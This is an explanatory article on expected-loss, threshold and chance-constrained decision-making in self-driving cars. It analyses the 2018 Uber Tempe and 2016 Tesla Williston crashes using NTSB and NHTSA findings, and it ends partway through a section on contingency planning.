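# Probabilistic decisions and point predictions in safety-critical AI: transparency and human control

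## How does deciding on a distribution differ from deciding on a point prediction?

Probabilistic decision-making in artificial intelligence means choosing an action by weighing several possible outcomes and their probabilities, instead of acting on a single best guess. The choice of method matters most in safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, whose mistakes can injure people. A car approaching a parked van must choose a speed without certainty about whether someone is standing behind the van, or what that person will do in the next two seconds. Statisticians have argued for decades that weighing the possibilities leads to better decisions. Some AI researchers also expect it to make a machine's behaviour easier to explain and easier for people to override, meaning to replace, stop or change what the machine would have done.

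Engineers usually divide driving into three jobs. Perception identifies what surrounds the car now, using cameras and often radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Prediction forecasts what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the steering and the speed. An engineer at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, used the same division in a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer. In a conventional system, developers train the components for these jobs separately. An end-to-end planner is one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving plan. According to *SUPER-AD* (2025), a paper on such planners, they greatly reduce manual engineering.

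Commercial self-driving systems can mix end-to-end and modular design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, but argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers can train end to end but that also outputs objects and road elements in a form other software can inspect, with a separate onboard layer checking each proposed trajectory. In any of these designs, engineers can have the parts of the system pass each other either point predictions or probabilities.

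Cars also differ in who has to watch the road. On the standard scale of automation, a Level 2 car steers and brakes while a driver supervises and must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, and nobody on board has to supervise. Human control therefore means different things in the two cars. The Level 2 driver can steer or brake, with perhaps a second or two to do so. In a driverless Level 4 taxi, there may only be a passenger who can request a stop and remote staff who can respond to the car's requests for guidance.

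### The rule of lowest expected loss

A point prediction is a single best guess, with no indication of how likely it is to be wrong. A predictive distribution is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. To choose an action from either one, a system also needs a loss function, which assigns a number to every combination of action and outcome to represent how bad it would be.

The statistician Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the classical rule for combining them. For each available action, multiply the loss under each outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results. The total is the expected loss of the action. Then take the action with the lowest total:

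$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_y p(y)\,L(a,y)$$

Here p(y) is the probability of outcome y, and L(a, y) is the loss from taking action a when y happens. Applying the rule does not require identifying the most likely outcome.

Suppose there is a 0.02 probability that a pedestrian will step out from behind a van. A collision carries a loss of 1,000 units. Braking prevents the collision but carries a loss of 5 units, for the delay and discomfort.

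| Action | Pedestrian steps out (0.02) | Nobody steps out (0.98) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |

Given the distribution, the car brakes. If the upstream component instead passes on a point prediction, it reports "no pedestrian", because the odds are 49 to 1 that nobody steps out. Under that prediction, continuing has a loss of 0 and braking has a loss of 5, so the car drives on. Over a thousand such cases, driving on produces about 20 collisions and a total loss of 20,000, whereas braking every time would produce a loss of 5,000.

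A predict-then-decide pipeline is a system in which one component predicts and a later one chooses an action. Here, the term refers only to pipelines that pass on just point predictions. Such a pipeline is weak in the van example because the most likely outcome differs from the outcome worth preparing for. Elkan (2001) makes the same observation about banking in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, noting that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

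### When a threshold does just as well

The example does not yet show that the car needs a distribution, because a detector that outputs only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" can lead to the same decisions. Continuing has an expected loss of 1,000 times the probability of a pedestrian, which equals the loss of 5 units from braking when the probability is 0.005. An engineer who knows both losses can therefore build the detector to output "pedestrian" whenever the probability exceeds 0.005. At the van, it outputs "pedestrian" and the car brakes, just as it would with the expected-loss planner, and the two will lead to the same action in every case with those losses.

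*Predictability and economic value*, a paper by Richardson at the European weather centre ECMWF, considers a user who can pay a cost C for protection against bad weather or risk a loss L. The user should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, and Richardson notes that choosing a threshold effectively turns a probability forecast into a yes/no one. Gneiting shows more generally that a forecaster who learns the loss function in advance can issue a point forecast that is optimal for it. In the van example, a point prediction fails when it ignores how bad each error is, as with the usual cut-off of 0.5, which treats stopping needlessly and killing a pedestrian as equally bad.

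The distribution becomes useful when the losses change from case to case. If a lorry is close behind the car on a wet road, so that braking carries a loss of 40, the break-even probability rises to 0.04, and at a probability of 0.02 the car should keep going. If instead the car is passing at walking pace, so that a collision carries a loss of 200, the expected loss of continuing falls to 4, which is again less than the loss from braking. The detector, with its alarm threshold fixed at 0.005, brakes in both cases. An engineer could compute a new threshold for each situation, but the component that applies it would need the probability to compare it with.

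*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) models how a bank decides whether to stop a transfer. In this model, the best threshold for the fraud probability is the administrative cost of a fraud alert divided by the amount of the transfer. If an alert costs €10, the bank should stop a €1,000 transfer when the probability of fraud is at least 1%, but a €50 transfer only when it is at least 20%.

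Richardson's rainfall figures give some idea of how much value users can lose when a forecast applies a single threshold for everyone. A yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead delivered up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast for users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3, but nothing for users with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2. When each user could set their own threshold on the forecast probabilities, everyone did better and a much wider range of users benefited. Some of the improvement must come from the ensemble of many model runs behind the probabilities, since the yes/no forecast used only one run, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the probabilistic format.

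A distribution is also more useful when one uncertain component feeds into another. Suppose the 0.02 probability that someone steps out from behind the van is the product of two estimates. The perception component gives a probability of 0.4 that the shape behind the van is a person, and the prediction component gives a probability of 0.05 that such a person would step out. If the perception component had to output a single answer, it would output the likelier one, "no person", and the prediction component would have no person to forecast. Information about the danger would then be lost before it reached any component that could weigh the consequences.

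Lowering the alarm level in perception to 0.1 would fix this for this pedestrian, since 0.1 times 0.05 is 0.005, but the right level depends on how likely a person is to step out, which prediction computes only afterwards. For a child chasing a ball, who steps out with probability 0.5, the alarm should sound at 0.01. For an adult walking away from the road, who steps out with probability 0.01, it should sound only at 0.5. An engineer could set the level low enough for the child, but the car would then brake for many shadows.

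### Where the probabilities sit

Calling a driving system "probabilistic" is imprecise, because the probabilities can describe three different things. They can describe the present scene, such as whether a shape is a person, how far away it is, and exactly where the car is. They can describe the future, such as whether the person will step out. Or they can describe the actions open to the system, as when a network gives "brake" a score of 0.9 and "continue" a score of 0.1. These last scores form a distribution over decisions. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on end-to-end driving, surveys methods that estimate uncertainty in road maps, in the predicted reward for an action, and in driving plans, which suggests how widely the practice varies.

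The expected-loss rule uses probabilities about the scene and the future to choose one action. A distribution over decisions assigns probabilities to the actions themselves, and a system can produce one without weighing outcomes. For example, a network trained to copy human drivers might give braking a score of 0.9 simply because nine in ten drivers in its training data braked. Nobody could work out from that score how likely a pedestrian is or how large a loss the system assigns to a collision.

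### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Researchers commonly sort uncertainty by its source, which helps in choosing a remedy. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation, such as a van blocking the view. More training data would not remove it, but a car can slow down or move to get a better view. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. For example, a network that has not been trained on images of people in carnival costumes is uncertain when it encounters one, even in perfect light.

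Definitions of epistemic uncertainty "vary dramatically", according to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents. For example, training might rule out all but two models, one certain that the pedestrian will step out and one certain that she will not. Epistemic uncertainty is then large if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many distinct quantities. They propose starting from the decision instead, and define the uncertainty in a belief as the expected loss that remains after taking the best action under that belief.

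Without more information, the car's best choice at the van is to brake, for a loss of 5. A car with perfect information would brake only in the 2% of cases where somebody steps out, for an average loss of 0.1. Finding out what is behind the van is therefore worth at most 4.9 units. Identifying an equally uncertain shape in a field beside the road would be worth nothing, because no answer would change the plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that consults a large, slow AI model in the cloud only when it predicts, from simulated driving, that the answer would improve the plan. In the CARLA driving simulator, it made half as many unnecessary calls as a system that consulted the cloud at fixed intervals, and it completed more of its routes.

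This arithmetic assumes that the 0.02 is accurate. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a system assigns 0.02 to each of a thousand vans, somebody should step out from behind about twenty of them. In *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (Davey, 2017), the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon warns that if another car will cut into the lane with probability 0.1 and the system computes 0.01, "you might end up making a fatal decision". The expected-loss rule does not correct such errors. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an action can be optimal given a system's beliefs even when those beliefs match reality badly.

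Good calibration is also not enough. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, describe a system that is perfectly calibrated but useless because it ignores its input and always reports the overall frequency of each outcome. In a city where one van in fifty hides somebody about to step out, such a system would assign 0.02 to every van, and the car would brake at all of them. A useful system also has to tell the dangerous vans from the harmless ones. Ferrer and Ramos argue that a system that does this well can be more useful than a better-calibrated one, provided its probabilities lead to good decisions. Whether the methods that produce such estimates work on real roads has to be tested.

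### The case from 2017 and its two further claims

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues turned these ideas into a programme for self-driving cars. They wanted every component to use Bayesian deep learning, in which neural networks attach probabilities to their outputs to reflect the limits of what they have learned. They were most concerned about errors passing from one component to the next, and cited a fatal 2016 crash in which, by their account, perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky.

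The main example is a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn left across the self-driving car's path. The perception component detects the car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If it outputs only hard labels, the prediction component receives no evidence of a turn, and the self-driving car continues into a collision. In the Bayesian version, perception may make the same mistakes, but it also outputs the probabilities that the indicator is flashing and that the car is in the turning lane. The prediction component uses these to compute the probability that the path will be blocked. The decision component then responds to the whole range of possible movements, and the self-driving car avoids the crash.

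This example illustrates how the system should work, but it assumes that outcome. If the perception component had given the indicator a probability of one in a million, the Bayesian car might also have driven on. McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that much remained to be done and that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet studied scene prediction with uncertain inputs. The final command to the steering and brakes is still a hard decision in their design, and they asked for accurate uncertainty mainly in the components before it.

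McAllister later helped test this idea in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared two prediction models with nearly the same architecture, HAICU and Trajectron++, by connecting each to the same planner in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. HAICU, unlike Trajectron++, can take as input the perception system's uncertainty about what kind of object it is tracking. With plans reaching eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. HAICU's single best predictions of where other vehicles would go were worse, but its distributions gave more probability to what then happened, which mattered more for a planner that uses the whole distribution.

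The result supports the 2017 case less directly than it appears to from the scores. The simulator's data contain no probabilities for object type, so HAICU drove without the input that distinguishes it. Its advantage must therefore come from how it had learned to shape its forecasts. A crude baseline that assumes every vehicle keeps its current speed and heading scored 0.72. Shah and colleagues also write that most autonomous vehicles still do not capture this kind of uncertainty, but they cite papers from 2019 and 2022, which are weak evidence about cars in 2026.

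McAllister and colleagues hoped for more than better driving. They organised their case around the themes of safety, interpretability and compliance because they reasoned that people will not use a safe car unless they also feel safe in it.

They wanted an interpretable car, one that can tell passengers what it observes and why it acts. If a passenger asks why it suddenly moved left, it should be able to answer, for example, that it was giving a cyclist more space. They expected the same openness to help engineers validate the system, and to help insurers and courts after a crash. Many of the techniques they discuss, such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, would work without probabilities. Probabilities are used in displays of where the system is unsure, or of where a pedestrian might go next.

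Compliance means obeying the law and the passenger's wishes. An uneasy passenger might ask the car to slow down, and it should do so whenever that is safe and legal. Compliance is connected to probabilities through the loss function. A car that only minimised the chance of collision would never move, so its designers have to trade safety against progress and comfort. McAllister and colleagues suggest that the user might adjust that trade-off. Setting this preference at the start of a journey gives the user fairly modest control, much less than being able to stop a car that is about to do something wrong.

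Leaving safety aside, the case for carrying uncertainty forward includes two claims that need separate tests: that it gives people a better explanation of what the system did, and that it makes the system easier for people to override. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) still makes the first claim, presenting a design that passes on uncertainty about other drivers' intentions, their paths and the car's own position as "explicit, interpretable quantities". Some who worry about opaque driving systems propose a remedy that doesn't rely on probabilities. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end networks and describes a separate layer that checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

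The van example shows that good decisions are not enough to support either claim. The detector with its alarm threshold at 0.005 and the expected-loss planner both brake. The detector would log "pedestrian", a label that is wrong 98 times in 100 at that level of risk. The planner would log a 2% chance of a pedestrian and a collision loss 200 times the loss from braking. That record is more accurate, but it explains the decision only to someone who can see and understand it. As for control, the planner keeps the probability separate from the losses, so someone who thinks the car is too timid could dispute either, while the detector's threshold combines the two losses into one number. An engineer with an afternoon to spare could use that separation, but a driver with one second left would need some other means of control.

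## Did hard predictions cause the fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018?

The 2016 crash that McAllister and colleagues cited left little record of what the car's software perceived, but a crash in 2018 left a detailed one. On the night of 18 March, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

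The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the system labelled the pedestrian in the last seconds before the crash and where it predicted she would go. The car was travelling at 44 or 45 mph for most of that time.

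| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; clear of the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
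| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

### What a change of label did

The system had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for anything unknown. A label usually came with a goal. For example, the system assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It predicted an object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. But whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the tracking history and treated the woman as a new object.

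Without earlier positions, the system had no movement to extrapolate, so after most changes of label it predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the system had some history again, but it assumed that the goal of a vehicle or bicycle was to travel along the left lane, not across it. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's lane.

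The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted her crossing even if it had. Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

Uber's design differed slightly from the predict-then-decide pipeline of the van example. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a companion document on the software, the system generated several possible paths for each object. It made its hard prediction earlier, when it assigned the object one label at a time, and all the paths depended on that label.

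The positions that the system discarded would have been enough to predict the collision. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, she was about 3 metres past the kerb of the central reservation. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, about 6 metres from the kerb judging by the lane widths, so she had covered roughly 3 metres in 1.7 seconds. At that pace she would reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar did detect her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. This is a rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements and not one of its findings. Still, it suggests that extending a straight line through her earlier positions, with no label and no probabilities, would have given more than two seconds' extra warning.

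### The second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system placed her directly in the car's path. It had planned to steer around her on the right, but that was no longer possible, and the software now classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second.

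In an emergency, the software began what the NTSB calls action suppression. It delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, which also gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

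If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software would brake up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the force of the impact, the software would instead sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was going 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

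The delay probably mattered less than the seconds the system had already lost. Based on the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the suppression began, and stopping within that distance required braking at more than 8 m/s². Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the software had to increase the braking slowly. To stop short of her within those limits, the car needed to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the sensors had already been detecting her for more than three seconds.

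### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

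The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department oversaw testing weakly.

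The NTSB did not include the changing labels in this statement of cause. It covered them in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable limitations of its software. Investigators considered identifying objects hard for any such system and expected Uber to have other protections for when the software failed. Uber had instead removed some, including the second operator in each car about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

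Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its standard system active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. In a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, the car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

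### Would probabilities have stopped the Uber car?

Suppose that, 2.6 seconds before impact, the perception component had passed on a probability for every label, such as 0.5 for bicycle, 0.3 for vehicle, 0.15 for other and 0.05 for pedestrian. These numbers are invented, since the NTSB's timeline gives only the winning labels. The prediction component could then have worked out paths under each label and weighted them by probability. Under the bicycle and vehicle labels, she would have been predicted to continue along the left lane, and under "other", to stay still. Only the pedestrian label left open the possibility of a crossing, and since the system assigned pedestrians no crossing goal, it would have needed her earlier positions to predict one. If it had discarded those positions whenever the most likely label changed, the total probability of a crossing would have stayed close to zero,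 and the label probabilities would have been little help.

A distribution could have helped more indirectly. A system that never settles on one label would not discard its tracking history because the label changed. It could have followed the woman continuously from the first lidar detection at 5.2 seconds, and her steady movement across the road would have counted as evidence under every label. With the losses in the van example, even a 0.005 probability that she would step into the car's lane would have been enough to justify braking. The system could therefore have braked in time, but this is only an inference because nobody built such a system.

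Uber fixed the problem more simply, by changing the software after the crash to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. Neither NTSB document mentions passing on label probabilities among the changes. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, it labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own test, and it can't show how much either fix contributed because, as the NTSB notes, the new version included other changes too.

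The crash does support a more general form of the argument by McAllister and colleagues about evidence lost between components. The system discarded this evidence, a series of positions, because its engineers had tied an object's history to its label. Either passing on probabilities or keeping the positions can prevent such a loss.

The missing goal is harder to fix with probabilities, because a forecast can give weight to a crossing only if its designers or training data have made crossing one of the possibilities. Uber could have anticipated this possibility. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained operators to expect them.

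Action suppression was a crude response to real uncertainty about whether the hazard existed. A planner that weighed expected losses could have considered gentle braking during that second, which does little harm if the alarm is false and gains some time if it is real. The planner would still have needed to assign sensible losses to each outcome. Uber's rule against hard braking when a collision was unavoidable in effect treated a crash at 39 mph as no worse than one at 25 mph. With losses like those, a planner would make the same choice even if it had perfect probabilities. Uber later removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and let the software increase the braking four times as fast. By the same rough calculation as before, braking under the new rules from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

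No forecast of the woman's path could have made the operator watch the road or made her supervisors check that she did. Better forecasts might have made the operator's attention unnecessary that night, but a test car with known gaps would still have needed an attentive operator. They could even have made it harder for her to stay attentive, since the research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people notice failures less often when a system rarely fails.

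### The white trailer in Florida

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph into the side of a trailer as the lorry pulling it turned left across the road. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver, who was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

The familiar explanation came from Tesla, whose statement, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky, and by 2017 McAllister and colleagues wrote that the software had mistaken one for the other. The difference between missing the trailer and mistaking it for sky matters to their argument,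 because software that confuses the two has at least registered something there and might have given some probability to the correct answer, while software that never registers an object has no such alternative to pass on.

Tesla's engineers were less certain in private. They gave US Senate staff two theories, according to *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), which relied on an unnamed person familiar with the discussions. Either the camera and the radar had both missed the lorry, or the camera had missed it and the computer had dismissed the radar signal as false, perhaps as a reflection from an overpass or a sign.

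The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation the following January without identifying a defect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) explains that Tesla's automatic braking was designed to prevent rear-end collisions. The camera software classified targets using a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, so it would not count the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and both sensors had to agree before the car would brake automatically. When NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path, and none of the manufacturers it surveyed had designed their braking for crossing traffic.

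The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) likewise concluded that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". Investigators found no sign in the car's data that it had detected any object before the crash. They could not directly check Tesla's account that the white trailer blended into the sky, because the camera images they recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. A white trailer can still blend into a pale sky in that light, so Tesla's account may be true. But the system was not built to recognise the side of a trailer, so it might well have missed one that stood out clearly against the sky.

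Whether probabilities would have helped depends on what the radar picked up. If it registered nothing, there was no uncertainty about the lorry to pass on. If Tesla's other theory is right, the rule that both sensors must agree discarded a useful warning, and a probabilistic system might have kept it. Suppose the radar signal alone implies a probability of 0.3 that something is blocking the road and 0.7 that the signal comes from an overhead sign. The camera reports no obstacle, as it always does for a sign. If the software accounts for the camera missing the sides of trailers 80% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of an obstacle only slightly, to about 0.26. If it assumes that the camera misses just 1% of obstacles, the probability falls to 0.004.

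At 0.26 the car should brake, even with the 0.04 threshold used in the van example when a lorry was close behind, while at 0.004 it should drive on. To benefit from combining the sensors in this way, the system would have needed an estimate of how poorly its camera recognised trailers from the side. Software trained mainly on the backs of vehicles may underestimate this epistemic uncertainty.

Tesla moved some way in this direction in September 2016, when it announced an update that would let the car brake on radar evidence without confirmation from the camera. According to Just Auto's *Tesla to make more use of radar for Autopilot*, the new software compared successive radar snapshots to judge whether an object was real and to assess the probability of a collision. False alarms were the main obstacle, because even the bottom of a soda can may appear large and dangerous on radar, as Fortune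 (2016) reported. Tesla planned to list harmless signs and bridges, and to delay radar-based braking until its data showed that false braking would be rare.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the updated car would probably have detected the trailer and braked, according to Transport Topics (2016). Neither investigation tested this claim, and a later crash gives some reason to doubt it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how another Tesla went under the side of a trailer and lost its roof in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The software could have changed in the more than two years after the 2016 update, so this crash does not directly test that update, but it shows that the problem persisted after the announcement.

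The NTSB attributed the Williston crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation. By the regulator's reconstruction, the lorry should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds, but he did not brake or steer. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It had shown him seven visual warnings, but its design let him continue after briefly touching the wheel.

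The NTSB also found that Autopilot's design contributed to his overreliance by letting him disengage for long periods and use it in ways that Tesla warned against. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The road near Williston had junctions and private driveways, yet Autopilot remained available there. The car already used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A yes-or-no check of the road type could have applied that restriction near Williston before the lorry came into view.

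## How does a self-driving car plan for several possible futures?

Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object, but in Tempe it predicted the pedestrian's crossing too late to avoid her. A planner can prepare for a crossing only if the forecast includes one, and it must then choose a single movement for the car before the outcome is known. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead, and the probability that she will cross is 0.2. The car can keep its speed, brake hard at once, or ease off for two seconds and then either speed up again or stop, depending on what she does.

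| Action | She stays (0.8) | She crosses (0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ease off, then branch | 3 | 25 | 7.4 |

A planner that weighs both futures slows the car gently so that a moderate stop remains possible, whereas one that uses only the most likely future, in which she stays where she is, keeps the car's speed constant. If the car slows by 1.5 m/s² for two seconds, it will be about 15 metres from her and can stop by braking at 3.9 m/s². At a constant 50 km/h, it would be 12 metres away and would have to brake at 7.9 m/s², harder than the 7 m/s² that Uber's software treated as an emergency.

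Easing off is best only when the car is unsure what she will do. If the car knew she would stay, it would keep its speed, and if it knew she would cross, it would brake at once, for a loss of 20 instead of the 25 from easing off. A planner that receives a single predicted future will therefore never ease off. A detector could trigger the right action only if it had a third output, such as "unsure", which would be a crude statement of probability. With these losses, easing off is best whenever the probability of a crossing is between about 0.003 and 0.77, so the estimate of 0.2 could be quite wrong without changing the decision.

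### Forecasting several paths for each road user

A trajectory is a series of positions, each with a time. If engineers train a network to output one trajectory per road user and penalise its distance from the actual trajectory, the network tends to predict an average of the possible trajectories. For a pedestrian who is equally likely to wait or to cross, the average ends in the middle of the road, which matches neither possibility.

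Most modern predictors output several trajectories for each road user, with a probability for each. *VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains its predictor this way. For each vehicle in the training data, it finds the predicted trajectory that ended closest to the vehicle's true position and corrects only that one. The others are not penalised, so they can specialise in other manoeuvres. A second training signal teaches the network how likely each trajectory is. Some predictors add a bell-shaped spread around each trajectory, as *RACP* (2024) does for each lane that a vehicle might take. The forecast then covers both which manoeuvre the vehicle will choose and exactly how it will carry it out.

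Separate forecasts for each road user are hard to combine. Six trajectories for each of five road users give 7,776 combinations, and many of them are implausible, such as two cars moving into the same gap. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that researchers now widely use predictors that forecast all road users jointly and account for how they affect each other.

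### Limiting the chance of a collision

The expected-loss rule requires someone to put a number on a collision. A chance constraint avoids this by setting a limit on the probability of a collision, written δ, and then looking for the plan u that has the lowest ordinary cost J, such as delay and discomfort, within that limit:

$$\min_u J(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{collision} \mid u) \le \delta$$

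With a limit of 0.01, the car in the example cannot keep its speed, because that carries a collision probability of 0.2. It eases off, as it would under the expected-loss rule. The two rules disagree when the risk is small, because the constraint ignores any risk below the limit. If the probability of a crossing is 0.008, keeping speed satisfies the constraint and causes no delay, so the car keeps its speed. Under the expected-loss rule it would ease off, because the expected loss is about 3.2 for easing off and 8 for keeping speed.

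Engineers also have to decide whether the limit applies to each step of a plan or to the whole plan. A planner might check each tenth of a second in a three-second plan separately. If each of the thirty steps had a 1% chance of collision and the risks were independent, the chance of a collision during the plan would be 26%. The risks are not independent, since a pedestrian who is out of the way at one moment will usually be out of the way a tenth of a second later, but the total could still be well above 1%.

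A planner can also keep the same losses but give more weight to the bad outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, and *Multi-modal Integrated Prediction and Decision-making with Adaptive Interaction Modality Explorations* (2024) suggests using it to make a car more averse to danger. In the example, the worst 20% of outcomes are the crossings. A planner that considers only those will brake hard, for a loss of 20 instead of 25. If it considers the worst half of outcomes, easing off has an average loss of 11.8 and is again the better choice. The forecast is the same in both cases, and the car acts differently only because the planner is set to be more or less cautious.

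### Planning to learn more before deciding

Neither rule covers how the car should value information it will get later. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) mathematically describes a problem in which some of what matters is hidden. It lists the hidden states (she intends to cross, or she does not), the actions, the observations the car might make, and the losses. It also specifies how actions change the state and how likely each observation is in each state. The planner assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, by Bayes' rule after each observation.

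Suppose 90% of pedestrians who are about to cross first step to the edge of the kerb, and 10% of those who aren't about to cross also step there. The probability that a pedestrian will cross then rises from 0.2 to 0.69 if she steps to the edge, and falls to 0.03 if she doesn't. An exact solution to a POMDP assigns an action to every possible belief, so it can include actions that gain information, such as creeping forward to see past a parked van.

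Planners cannot compute exact solutions for real traffic. With only five actions and four possible observations at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion possible sequences. Practical planners sample a small fraction of these sequences or look only a few steps ahead.

Contingency planning simplifies the problem by assuming that the car will learn which future it is in at one moment, called the branching time. Before then the plan contains a single set of controls, and afterwards it contains a separate branch for each future. In its general form, the planner minimises the cost of the shared part plus the cost of each branch k weighted by its probability:

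$$\min \; C_{\text{shared}} + \sum_k p_k\, C_k$$

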